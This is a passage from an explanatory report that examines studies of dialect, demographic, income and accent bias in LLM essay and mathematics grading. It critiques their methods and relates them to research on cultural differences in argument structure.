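A prompt that described AAVE features reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them. The prompt also told GPT-4 to treat the essays as if students had been asked to write in their own voice. That changes the task as well as how the grader treats dialect, because AAVE is acceptable in an essay that invites a personal voice. A teacher who wants students to practise Standard English couldn't use the same instruction.

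### Essays, mathematics and programming

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested a wider range of subjects and styles. They wrote 60 correct answers in standard academic English, 20 each for mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essays. They then rewrote each answer once with grammar and spelling errors, once in informal language, and once with phrasing meant to resemble a non-native speaker's, for a total of 180 rewrites. One informal mathematics answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides so 2x = 8" and ends "boom x = 4".

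Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored all 240 texts from 1 to 10. Their instructions were not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows the average number of points an essay lost with each kind of rewrite.

| Essay rewrite | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
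| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the average differences were only about 0.07 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The only significant result in those subjects was Qwen's penalty of 0.40 for non-native phrasing in mathematics. With 12 tests across the two subjects, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

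Jadhav and colleagues report an effect size of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on informal essays. They divided the average penalty by the standard deviation of the penalties, whereas a standardized mean difference divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Their figure therefore shows that the penalty was very consistent, not that it was enormous. Since the scores were whole numbers, the published average and effect size imply that at least 16 of the 20 informal essays lost exactly two points.

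Such a uniform loss looks more like a reaction to the style than to what each essay argues. On the rubric, a score of 6 or 7 means that an answer is partly correct but has missing elements. An essay that fell from 9 to 7 would therefore count as incomplete, even though the researchers had tried to leave its content unchanged.

The biggest uncertainty in the study is whether the rewrites kept the content of the originals. Jadhav and colleagues wrote both versions and assigned one human score to each question, and nobody independently scored the rewrites for content. An algebra step like "2x = 8" stays the same in almost any style, but rewording an essay can change its argument. For example, changing "Social media may contribute to anxiety in some teenagers" to "social media makes teens super anxious" makes the sentence less formal, but it also makes the claim stronger, so it needs more evidence.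 A careful grader could mark the second version down for that reason alone, regardless of the slang.

The penalties were much larger in essays than in mathematics. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference to the subjectivity of essay grading, but their rewrites may also have changed the content of essays more than that of mathematics answers. Having several people score the rewrites for content, without knowing what the study was about, would help distinguish these explanations.

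The grammar results are the best evidence of bias because spelling mistakes and missing articles are less likely to alter an argument than a complete change of style is. Llama scored essays with these errors 0.60 points lower, and Qwen scored them 0.30 points lower. The models were probably marking down grammar despite the prompt's instruction to ignore it, though some of the errors may have made sentences harder to understand.

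Jadhav and colleagues didn't test a prompt without the instruction, so their study doesn't show that it was useless, though they describe the result as a failure of prompt-based debiasing. Without the instruction, Llama might have taken off three points for informal language instead of two.

Twenty essays are enough to detect penalties this consistent, but they all came from the same small team, and other people's informal English might lead to different results. Both models date from 2024, and researchers have not shown that their successors behave the same way.

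Researchers can check rewrites with people who speak the variety. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers of African American English rated sentences that a language model had converted into their dialect, giving them an average of 7.97 out of 10 for realism. The speakers also compared these sentences with another system's conversions for fluency, coherence, understandability and overall quality. A study of grading would also need to check that the rewrites keep the original meaning, because a realistic sentence can still mean something slightly different.

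### Real mathematics answers

Siedahmed and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, taking real answers that contained non-standard English and making them more standard. The answers came from ASSISTments, an online platform where American students explain their reasoning in mathematics. The platform doesn't record students' race, so the researchers chose schools with many African American students. Their sample had 394 answers from 75 schools, mostly in the South.

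Each answer contained at least one of four features:

- 97 had negative concord, as in "He didn't do no homework".
- 106 had a verb form that doesn't agree with its subject in Standard English, as in "They is not the same".
- 139 had "done" for "did", as in "I done it this way".
- 52 had the habitual "be", as in "Sometimes they be $20".

The first three features also occur in other American dialects, so some of the students may not have spoken AAVE. For every answer, one researcher made a control by replacing the target feature with its standard form and changing nothing else. GPT-4o then scored the originals and the controls from 0 to 4.

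The originals scored 0.02 points lower on average (p = 0.713), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 points lower to 0.09 points higher. The study therefore detected no penalty, and a large average penalty for a single feature is unlikely. The interval is about as wide as it would be for two unrelated sets of 394 answers. Siedahmed and colleagues say they compared each original with its own control, which should normally have produced a narrower interval.

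An average across all four features could also hide a penalty for one of them. If GPT-4o took half a point off every answer with the habitual "be" and ignored the other three features, the overall average would fall by only 0.07 points, well within the interval. Siedahmed and colleagues considered the habitual "be" the feature most likely to cause trouble, because other American dialects rarely use it. However, only 52 answers contained it, too few for a separate conclusion.

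Many of the answers also had little room to lose marks. GPT-4o gave the originals an average of only 1.36, and the spread of the scores implies that at least four in ten received a 0 or a 1. Under the rubric, a 0 means the student didn't try, so dialect alone could hardly lower a score of 1. A bias that affects mainly good answers would be hard to detect in this set.

The controls weren't entirely in Standard English either. One still contained "he need to pay back", and others kept misspellings and incomplete sentences. The researchers designed the controls this way to test whether one feature mattered, but the comparison provides little evidence of how GPT-4o would score the same answer written entirely in Standard English.

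At least one control also reversed the student's meaning. The student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", which in a dialect with negative concord means that nobody can pay more than $12. In the control, this became "any one can pay more than 12$ dollars". If the original was right, the control deserved a lower score for being wrong, which would hide any penalty for dialect. This is one of 11 examples in the paper, and they don't show how common the problem was.

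### A prompt that named AAVE

Siedahmed and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second prompt, in which they listed the four features, told GPT-4o not to grade students on their use of AAVE, and asked it to treat standard English and dialects the same. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the controls. On a four-point scale, 0.34 is 8.5% of the maximum, enough to change some students' letter grades.

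The second prompt also changed the rubric. The first required complete and correct work "with complete explanation or justification" for a 4, and the second dropped the explanation requirement. A correct answer with an incomplete explanation could therefore score higher under the second prompt for reasons unrelated to dialect. Both prompts listed correct work with insufficient explanation under a 3, so the second was less clear about whether GPT-4o should give such answers a 3 or a 4.

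The increase was about 0.08 larger for the originals, which might still be a sign that the dialect instruction helped. Siedahmed and colleagues interpret part of the change as an effect of dialect. But the originals and controls didn't differ significantly with either prompt, and the paper doesn't report a test of the difference between the increases. The rest of the increase could come from the easier rubric, greater leniency towards the dialect features that remained in the controls, or both.

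Using the same rubric in both prompts would show what the dialect instruction did. The researchers would also need answers entirely in Standard English, to check whether the instruction simply makes GPT-4o more generous, and human scores, to check whether the higher marks are more accurate. The second prompt may be good, but the experiment can't show whether a teacher should use it.

### One answer in both experiments

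One of the real students wrote, "No. Because you is adding 200 and then subtracting 100." Siedahmed and colleagues changed "is" to "are" and left the rest unchanged, including the incomplete sentence. Apart from random variation, any difference between GPT-4o's scores for the two versions would have to come from that one word.

In Jadhav and colleagues' design, the answer would start out polished, perhaps as "No, because you are adding 200 and then subtracting 100, so you finish with 100 more than you started with." An informal version might be "nah cuz u add 200 n then take away 100 so ur up 100". Nearly every word has changed, so if the score fell, nobody could tell whether the cause was "nah", the spelling, the missing punctuation or the slightly shorter explanation.

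The first design can isolate the effect of a single feature, such as changing "is" to "are", while the second can show whether the whole style matters. Johnson and VanBrackle inserted eight features into each essay because readers in a pilot study noticed a pattern at that number. If a model also reacts to an accumulation of features, changing one of them may have no effect. Small penalties could also add up. A penalty of 0.05 points per feature would not show up in the results from Siedahmed and colleagues, but eight of them would lower a student's score by 0.4 points.

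The answers also differed in quality. Jadhav and colleagues used good answers, which had plenty of room to lose marks, while many of the students' answers already had low scores. Real answers are better evidence of what happens in a classroom, but their mistakes and missing explanations make a small effect of dialect harder to detect. The models differed too, and GPT-4o might have scored the constructed essays more or less harshly than Llama and Qwen did.

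The subject being graded probably matters most. Llama and Qwen penalised informal essays heavily but deducted almost nothing from mathematics answers rewritten in the same style, so the two studies largely agree about mathematics. That agreement has limits. Jadhav and colleagues describe mathematics answers with clearly verifiable results, and a correct equation is easier to recognise than a verbal explanation of why two answers are the same. Siedahmed and colleagues tested more verbal answers but changed only one feature at a time.

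Siedahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found a difference if they had removed every AAVE feature. The most useful next experiment would be to do this with good answers, in both mathematics and essays. If human readers confirmed that each original answer and its rewritten version made the same points, a gap between their scores would be strong evidence of scoring bias.

### Science explanations with non-standard grammar

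In *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations*, Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025) studied another subject in which content should matter more than grammar. Their grader, PyrEval, converts parts of an essay into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compares them with sample sentences expressing six ideas about energy and roller coasters. A student earns one point for each idea and gets no overall mark for the quality of the writing. PyrEval isn't an LLM grader in this report's sense.

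Of the 307 eighth-grade essays, 122 contained at least one grammatical feature from categories that Kim and colleagues based on Johnson and VanBrackle's. The researchers looked for sentences that contained both such a feature and one of the six ideas, and PyrEval's assessment matched their own 90% of the time. The assessments differed in 17 essays, but in 16 of these PyrEval had credited the same idea in another sentence, so the student kept the point.

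In the remaining essay, a student began a sentence about closed systems with "The law conservation of energy states energy can't be gained or lost". PyrEval gave the sentence a similarity of 0.49 to the idea, just below the cutoff of 0.50. Kim and colleagues conclude that the cutoff caused the miss, and that PyrEval never penalised a student for non-standard grammar. But they don't report rescoring the sentence with the missing "of" restored, which could have been enough to raise it to the cutoff.

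The result is still encouraging, because a grader that looks for particular ideas has fewer opportunities to react to an essay's general style. However, the researchers checked PyrEval's matches only in the essays with non-standard features, so there is no figure from the other 185 essays to compare with the 90%. The result also doesn't show that an LLM would be equally fair with the same checklist, because grammar could affect its judgment of whether an idea is present.

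### Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English

None of these grading experiments tests Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean English as an established variety. The closest is the non-native phrasing in the study by Jadhav and colleagues. One of their examples, "2x is becoming 8", resembles the Indian English "Mohan is having two houses", so the essay penalties of 1.35 and 0.90 points might partly reflect a penalty for Indian English. But the study can't isolate that effect, because the rewrites also included misused articles, unusual prepositions and phrases translated directly from other languages.

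Fleisig and colleagues included all three varieties but tested replies to messages. Several other studies rewrite questions in different dialects and test whether models can answer them. *EnDive* (2025) translates questions about language, mathematics, algorithms and logic into five dialects, guided by examples that native speakers have verified. *That Ain't Right* (2025) uses AAVE and a West African variety of English, and reports a notable drop in accuracy for one of them.

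A model that misunderstands a dialect will probably do worse at both answering questions and grading answers in that dialect. If it misreads a Nigerian student's explanation, it may mark a correct step as wrong, which could lower the content score even if the model ignores grammar as the prompt requires.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that models recognise matched texts in Standard American English and other dialects as equivalent in meaning, yet still perform differently on them. To rule out grading bias, a school would therefore need to compare a model's scores for the same answer in each dialect, not just check that it can translate a few sentences correctly.

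The effect may also depend heavily on which dialect features an answer contains. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), three grammatical rules accounted for most of the accuracy that models lost on dialect questions. If grading works similarly, one Indian English answer might receive a fair score and another a large penalty, and an average for Indian English would be a poor guide to either.

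A good matched test would start with answers written by speakers of the variety, including strong answers whose grades have room to fall. Other speakers could check that the standard English versions keep the meaning, and subject teachers could score the content of both versions. The researchers would need enough examples of each feature to see which features affected the grade. Results for features also found in learners' English, such as missing articles, would apply to learners as well.

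## Scoring the same words from different writers

Rewriting an answer can change its meaning. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the text the same and changing only the information the model gets about the writer, so that a difference in scores can't come from the quality of the text.

A single pair of scores proves little, because a model can give the same essay different scores even when the prompt does not change. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison and check whether the difference is consistent.

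In the simplest version of the design, the prompt states the writer's identity. But a model may also infer identity from the work itself, such as from a mention of a family celebration, grammar that suggests the writer's first language, or a speaker's accent in a recording. These inferences are harder to study than stated identities because researchers can't prevent them while keeping the work the same.

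### Feedback that changes with a label

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders. Half were addressed to the student's principal and discussed compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models (70 billion and 8 billion parameters) commented on every essay in the role of a middle school English teacher.

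The researchers then added one sentence about the student to the prompt, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student has an English language learner designation". Each model commented on every essay with each label and with no label.

Tan and colleagues asked for feedback rather than grades, and looked for words that a label made more common. For each label, they compared a word's odds of appearing in the labelled feedback with its odds in feedback on the same essays under a contrasting label, such as "White" for "Black". English learners and students with learning disabilities had no contrasting label, so they used unlabelled feedback for comparison. They kept words whose difference was statistically significant in more than one model, and listed the 20 most distinctive.

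The table shows how much of the feedback came from each list, leaving out very common words and words tied to the essay topic. Each labelled figure is the average for unlabelled feedback plus the change that Tan and colleagues estimated.

| Label | No label | With the label | With the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | – |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | – |
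| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high achievement) |

The English-learner list includes "spelling", "verb", "tense" and "mistake". The listed words' share of the feedback rose by 78%, while words such as "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" became rarer. GPT-4o wrote to one student labeled as an English learner, "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." Without a label, it wrote comments such as "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim."

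A lower-case "i" is a real error, and it helps a student to know about it. But the same essay, with the same error, drew more comments about its argument when it wasn't labeled as an English learner's work.

When a student was labelled "Black", the models used more words of praise, such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful", and more words like "systemic" and "stereotype". For students labelled "Hispanic", they more often used "English", "vocabulary", "verb", "family" and "cultural". GPT-4o advised one student labelled Asian to capitalise "i think" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

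Tan and colleagues conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism. They compare this with research on teachers, some of whom praise minority students too much and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. They also write that the feedback reflected an assumption that Black students had limited English. Their word list supports this claim less well, because "grammar", "spelling" and "correct" were all less common with the label "Black" than with the label "White".

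The evidence for less criticism comes from word choice in the feedback and the researchers' reading of the comments. They didn't count the criticisms in each piece of feedback or have teachers rate how useful it was, so the study doesn't show how much helpful advice a student would lose.

Tan and colleagues' method also accounts for some of the increases in the table. They chose words that were more common in the labelled feedback, then measured how common those words were in the same feedback. Choosing the words from half of the essays and counting them in the other half would have avoided this. With 2,400 pieces of feedback per label, chance is unlikely to explain an increase as large as the one for English learners, but the exact figures are probably a little too high.

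The 180% increase that Tan and colleagues report for the label "Black" started from a low base, with the share rising from about one word in 100 to three. The lists for race and gender also depended heavily on the topic. Only 24% to 38% of their top words were the same for both assignments, compared with 63% to 72% for achievement, language status, disability and motivation. A letter about community service gives a model an obvious opening to write about young Black leaders that an essay about a hill on Mars doesn't.

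These findings don't show that the labels would change a grade, since a model could write different comments and still give the same score. Many graders write their reasoning before the score, so a label that changes the reasoning could also change the score, but Tan and colleagues didn't test that. Labels also can't explain every gap between groups. In the ETS study, GPT-4o's scores fell furthest below the human scores for Asian American students, even though the model wasn't given anyone's race.

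### Labels that nobody types

Tan and colleagues also tried names associated with particular groups, such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, which matters because a teacher may never tell a model that a student is Black. Some of the same language appeared, but the effects were smaller and less consistent than with explicit labels. The students' real backgrounds had even less influence than the names. The effect of a label was often around ten times that of the actual characteristics of the student or the essay.

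This suggests that keeping labels out of the prompt would remove much of the problem. That may be difficult, because schools increasingly connect feedback tools to systems that hold students' records, and most companies don't disclose what their prompts contain. A teacher could therefore use a tool without realising that its prompts include a student's language status.

Labels can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* (2026) describes an MIT experiment in which researchers put short biographies of the user before multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave fewer correct answers to users with little education. Accuracy also fell for non-native speakers of English, and the drops tended to be largest for non-native speakers with little education.

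The MIT result is easier to interpret than a change in tone, because people can disagree about whether a student needs more praise, but a wrong answer is worse than a right one for everybody. However, the result concerns answers to questions rather than grades, and all three models are old.

### Is it bias to adapt feedback to a student?

Good teachers adapt their advice to the student. An English learner who writes "i think" may not know that "I" is capitalized, while a native speaker probably just forgot, so the learner may benefit more from an explanation. On this view, the models in *Marked Pedagogies* adapted their feedback as a thoughtful teacher would.

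The prompt encouraged the model to tailor its feedback to the student. Tan and colleagues asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", then told the model that the student was an English learner. A model that follows instructions will probably treat that information as relevant. A prompt that only asked for comments on the essay might have produced smaller differences in feedback.

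Tan and Phalen accept that feedback should vary. In a statement to Fox News, which covered the paper in *Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females*, they said that "good teaching is often responsive to students' skills, needs, and experiences." They object to how the models used the labels. Some students got praise in place of useful criticism, and English learners got feedback that was "intensely negative and corrective". Both kinds of feedback gave students less chance to become better writers.

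Much of the disagreement depends on whether a label gives the model information about the student's needs that isn't in the essay. The label "English learner" might, but "Hispanic" doesn't, because many Hispanic students speak English as their first language. A model that gives a student more English corrections for being Hispanic is relying on a stereotype, even if each correction is accurate.

Adapting feedback to a label can do harm, even when the label is relevant, if it displaces too many other useful comments. Students read a limited number of comments, and more comments on verbs usually mean fewer on evidence. The best test would be to have two groups of English learners revise their essays, each with one kind of feedback, and see which group improves more. Tan and colleagues didn't do this, so their study shows that the models adapt to labels, but not how much students gain or lose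 as a result.

A teacher can get many of the benefits of personalised feedback without mentioning a student's identity. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes how Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, uses an AI writing coach she developed. She gives it her rubric and a goal for the student, such as writing four or five sentences per answer instead of one to three. These specify what the student needs to practise, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the student's background.

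Tan and colleagues don't think schools should withhold all information about students. They write that adapting to a student may be better than ignoring who the student is, as long as developers make the teaching approach explicit and schools can hold them to it. They also doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, but their experiment can't confirm that prediction because, as Sparks notes, it didn't include the newest models.

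A teacher may reasonably give two students different advice about identical essays, but if the score measures the essay's quality, both students should get the same score.

### Signs of income in mathematics answers

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, tests the scores given to two versions of a student's mathematics work. Its author wrote both versions with the same calculations but different signs of family income. In one, the student's mother buys organic quinoa at Whole Foods, an expensive grocery chain, and other problems mention a Tesla and violin recitals. In the other, she buys rice at Dollar General, a discount chain, and other problems mention a pickup truck and quinceañeras, Latin American celebrations of a girl's fifteenth birthday.

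Eight models graded each version 30 times. Four of the six answers were correct, so both versions should have scored 67%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the lower-income version 10.2 points less on average, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it 2.1 points less. GPT-4o mini gave it 1.0 point more, which could easily be chance. The other five models showed no difference.

In those five results, the models gave both versions full marks, although a third of the answers were wrong. A grader that marks everything as correct can't score one student lower than another, so the results don't show whether the models would be fair when they do take off marks.

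The differences for Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo are statistically significant, but all 30 gradings used the same pair of texts. The results show only that these models reliably scored one of the two texts higher. Testing whether they favour richer students in general would require many different texts.

The two versions also differ in more than income. Quinceañeras suggest a Hispanic family, so a model could be reacting to ethnicity. The answer to the shopping problem is $23.03 in the higher-income example but "$23.0" in the lower-income one, which may be a typing error in the published abstract. If the models also saw "$23.0", a strict grader could have had a legitimate reason to take off marks. With six equally weighted answers, marking that one wrong in about six out of ten gradings would lower the average by 10 points, as much as the gap for Gemini.

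The experiment would be much stronger with a few hundred problems and only the shop's name changed in each. It would also need more than one kind of mistake, so that the graders had to decide how much partial credit to give. As it stands, the study is a good reason to test graders for this kind of bias, but weak evidence that the bias exists.

### When a model can guess the writer's first language

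A model may still infer something about the writer from an essay when labels are removed from the prompt. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether GPT-4o could identify from an essay whether the student was a native speaker of English. They used 5,592 essays on six topics from PERSUADE 2.0, the American collection of over 25,000. Non-native speakers wrote 561 of the 5,592.

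GPT-4o correctly guessed whether the writer was a native speaker for between 75% and 87% of the essays on each topic, leaving out the few for which it answered "uncertain". But 90% of the writers were native speakers, so calling every writer native would have been right more often on five of the six topics.

On one topic, summer projects, only 26 of the 875 writers were non-native speakers, but GPT-4o guessed wrong about 115 times. Most of these errors must have been native speakers it labeled non-native. Native speakers wrote at least four in five of the essays it labeled non-native. It did better on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. It was right 86% of the time on that topic, compared with 75% for always guessing "native", so it did detect some signs of first language.

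If GPT-4o gives lower scores to writers it classifies as non-native, many of the students affected could be native speakers with weak grammar. Comparing native and non-native students would then understate the problem, because some native speakers would get lower scores too.

In a separate session, GPT-4o scored the same essays from 1 to 6. When it had guessed the writer's background correctly, its scores were an average of 0.21 points further from the human scores for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had guessed wrongly or said it was uncertain, its scores were 0.04 points closer to the human scores for non-native speakers than for native speakers.

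Yang and colleagues also fitted a regression, which can be written as:

error = a + b × non-native + c × correct guess + d × (non-native × correct guess)

"Non-native" and "correct guess" are each 1 if true and 0 if not. The coefficient c is the change in error associated with a correct guess for a native speaker, and c + d is the change for a non-native speaker. Across all the essays, c was −0.16 and d was 0.50, so a correct guess was associated with an error 0.16 points lower for native speakers and 0.34 points higher for non-native speakers.

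The coefficient d was positive and statistically significant for three of the six topics, negative and significant for one (−0.49, for essays about compulsory extracurricular activities), and not significant for the other two. The mix of topics may explain part of the overall result, because two thirds of the non-native speakers' essays were about distance learning, compared with 22% of the native speakers', and GPT-4o's errors were largest on that topic. It can't explain all of the result, because d was 0.72 for distance learning alone.

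As in Huang and Wilson's study, a larger error doesn't necessarily mean a lower score. Some average errors in the regression tables are negative, so the sign must show the direction of the error, but the paper doesn't state whether a positive error means GPT-4o scored too high or too low.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment with labels, because Yang and colleagues couldn't choose which essays GPT-4o would recognise. Essays that are easy to identify as non-native probably contain more grammatical errors, and may be shorter or less well organised. Any of these differences could affect the score, whether or not the model infers anything about the writer's first language.

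Score compression could produce the whole pattern without any bias. Suppose a positive error means the score is too high. The non-native speakers GPT-4o recognises would mostly have written weak essays, so compression would raise their errors. The native speakers it recognises would mostly have written strong essays, so compression would lower theirs. The regression would then show a negative c and a positive d, as it did.

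Yang and colleagues calculated one measure of bias that controls for the human score, which should remove most of the effect of compression. On this measure, native and non-native speakers still differed significantly among the correctly identified essays, but not among the others. This is some evidence of real bias. However, about four in five essays were correctly identified, and a difference is easier to detect in a larger group. Random error in the human scores could also contribute to the difference.

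Researchers could get more convincing evidence by scoring the same essay twice, once with "The student is a native speaker of English" in the prompt and once with "The student is not a native speaker of English". This would show whether telling GPT-4o that a writer is non-native changes the score, though not what GPT-4o infers when there is no label.

In the same paper, however, GPT-4o rarely guessed a student's gender, and its scores showed little gender bias. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4's scoring bias didn't vary significantly by gender or first language.

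### The same script in different accents

The accent in a spoken answer reveals something about the speaker even if the prompt doesn't. Researchers at the University of Washington had four audio models rate identical content spoken in American, British, Indian, Chinese and Nigerian accents. According to Qazinform's *AI models rank English accents differently, raising fairness concerns*, the models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Audio 1.5 and Qwen 3 Omni. They rated the content and delivery of job interviews, conference presentations and spoken English tests on a seven-point scale.

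American and British speakers scored highest, Indian speakers were in the middle, and Chinese and Nigerian speakers generally scored lowest. Scores tended to be lower for accents that sounded less like American English.

A test of spoken English may fairly take marks off for delivery that is hard to follow, but content scores should not depend on accent. Qazinform gives the order of the accents but not the size of the gaps between them, and it doesn't report content and delivery scores separately. Its report therefore shows that accent affected the ratings, but not how much it affected the content scores.

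The models could transcribe the accented speech accurately, yet their explanations described some Chinese and Nigerian speakers as difficult to understand. The accurate transcription makes it less likely that the lower scores came from mishearing, but doesn't rule it out. A model that can transcribe every word when asked may still process an unfamiliar accent less well while rating an interview.

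The researchers used AI-generated voices, which makes it easier to keep everything except the accent the same, but an artificial Nigerian accent may not sound much like a real one. They therefore also tested recordings of 52 people from the five countries and found even larger differences between accents. Some of the increase may come from variation in the speakers' speed, fluency and microphone quality, but these factors are much less likely to explain the differences found with the artificial voices.

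Other recent studies suggest that the effect depends on the task. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examines how helpful audio models' replies are when the same request is spoken in six accents. Replies to an Eastern European accent lost more often than they won against replies to every other accent. But when an LLM judge picked the best and worst replies from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

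*VIBE* (2026) covers five tasks using recordings of real speakers. On a set of recordings from 24 speakers, it found the least accent bias when models reviewed job candidates, with an average of 1.97 on its scale, and the most when they gave advice, with 8.25. Reviewing candidates is closer to grading than giving advice is, so this result is more encouraging than the one from Washington. But a small bias can still matter if it consistently lowers the same people's scores.

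Human interviewers also show bias against non-standard accents. *A Meta‐Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) found that this bias was strongly related to stereotypes of the speakers as less competent. How easy the speakers were to understand made no significant difference. An audio model that learns from human ratings could pick up the same bias.

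Grading a transcript would keep a speaker's accent from affecting the grade, but only if the transcript is equally accurate for everyone. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major speech-to-text systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for White ones. A student could lose marks for words that the software got wrong, and a teacher who saw only the transcript could not tell.

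## Do graders prefer Anglo-American argument structure?

Essays in perfect Standard English that give no clue to who wrote them can still differ in how they order an argument. American and British schools usually teach a thesis-first structure, in which the writer states a claim and then supports it point by point. Other writers give their reasons first and reach the claim at the end, or leave readers to work it out. An LLM grader that marks their essays down for this may be measuring familiarity with a convention instead of the quality of the reasoning.

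Organisation may also contribute to the differences between first languages in Gayed's TOEFL study. But linguists disagree about how much culture determines how people organise essays, and some of the best-known claims rest on little evidence.

### Kaplan's thought patterns

In the 1960s, American instructors wrote comments such as "Lacks organization" on the essays of foreign students who had mastered English sentence structure. Kaplan (1966) argued in *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education* that these students were following the conventions of their own cultures.

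In Kaplan's account, an English paragraph moves in a straight line, usually opening with a topic statement, then dividing the topic into parts and supporting each with examples. He described Arabic writers as building paragraphs from parallel statements, where the second half of a sentence restates, completes or contrasts with the first. Chinese and Korean writers, he thought, circle around a subject without addressing it directly, while French and Spanish writers are freer to digress. He summed up the differences in five diagrams, with an arrow for English and a spiral for "Oriental" writing.

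He based this on nearly 600 English compositions he collected from foreign students between 1963 and 1965. He didn't report how many followed each pattern, and he had no matching essays by American students or by the same students in their own languages. A digressive essay could therefore reflect the writer's culture, weak English or lack of practice.

Kaplan's example of Korean indirection is a five-sentence composition about college education that includes the words "if no education to us, we should to go living hell". He acknowledges that this student's English was weaker than that of the Arabic speakers he quotes. The Russian diagram is based on a single translated paragraph. The collection included only one composition by a Russian speaker, which he set aside because the group was too small.

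Kaplan limits his description of "Oriental" writing to Chinese and Korean in a footnote. He excludes Japanese, although Japanese students wrote 135 of the 381 compositions in that group, more than speakers of any other language. Later writers have still cited him as evidence that Japanese writing is circular.

The article is more careful than its diagrams. Kaplan calls the English pattern neither better nor worse than others, says the categories overlap, and asks for much more accurate descriptions. He also notes that an English paragraph can give a series of examples and end with a statement that draws them together. So even in his account, putting the claim last is a normal option in English.

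### Who has to make the point clear

The linguist John Hinds shifted attention from the shape of a text to how writer and reader divide the work. In *Reader versus Writer Responsibility* (1987), he argued that writers in English are expected to make their point and its connections explicit, while readers of Japanese are expected to do more of that work themselves. *Digression and indirectness in Japanese writing* describes three English conventions: moving in a straight line towards an explicit conclusion, leaving out anything off topic, and signposting (telling readers how the text is organised).

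The difference can affect how much a writer explains. *Whose Job Is It to Make "Good" Writing?*, a Howard Community College chapter for students, uses the example of a science paper on climate change. English readers would expect the writer to explain what climate change is before making a point. Chinese or Japanese readers might feel slightly insulted that the writer thought they needed the explanation. If so, a grader could mark an essay down for background that the writer left out to be polite.

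Some students find the English conventions strange. In George Mason University's *Reader-Writer Responsible*, many interviewees said they didn't understand why American teachers emphasize an explicit thesis and topic sentences so much.

In *Inductive, Deductive, Quasi-Inductive* (1990), Hinds later found that writers of expository prose in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Thai often delayed stating their purpose. English-speaking readers who don't find a claim at the start expect an inductive text, in which evidence leads to a conclusion. In the texts Hinds discussed, the ending may follow only loosely from what comes before, because the writer wants readers to think about a subject more than to accept a claim. English-speaking readers may therefore mistake such a text for a failed proof.

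If Hinds is right, a thesis-last essay with tight reasoning should do fairly well with English-speaking readers, and a looser essay should do much worse. A study of LLM graders would need to test the two kinds of essay separately.

### Culture, schooling or proficiency?

Bernard Mohan and Winnie Au-Yeung Lo challenged Kaplan's explanation in *Academic Writing and Chinese Students* (1985). They argued that Chinese prose, both classical and modern, isn't organised very differently from English prose. Students from Hong Kong had trouble with English essays partly because their English lessons concentrated on correct sentences and gave them little practice in organising a whole text. Native speakers also take years to learn how to organise a text.

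Ryuko Kubota objected that research of this kind stereotypes cultures. In *A Reevaluation of the Uniqueness of Japanese Written Discourse* (1997), she criticised researchers for generalising from a few types of Japanese text. Hinds had relied heavily on a newspaper column, and columns are a poor guide to student essays in either Japan or America. Japanese writing also has more than one traditional structure. The four-part *ki-shō-ten-ketsu*, which comes from classical Chinese poetry, includes an unexpected turn before the conclusion, while the three-part *jo-ha-kyū*, from Noh drama, is fairly linear.

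A year later, Kubota published a study of Japanese university students who wrote essays in both Japanese and English. About half used a similar structure in the two languages. Students whose Japanese essays were well organised also tended to organise their English essays well, which we wouldn't expect if the two cultural patterns simply conflicted. English proficiency and experience of writing in English mattered too.

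Ulla Connor, who surveyed the field in *Contrastive Rhetoric* (1996), accepted that it needed a less rigid idea of culture and later renamed it intercultural rhetoric. In her version, researchers compare texts of the same kind, such as grant proposals, and consider the writer's education, profession and audience as well as nationality. Connor still thinks differences between groups of texts are worth studying.

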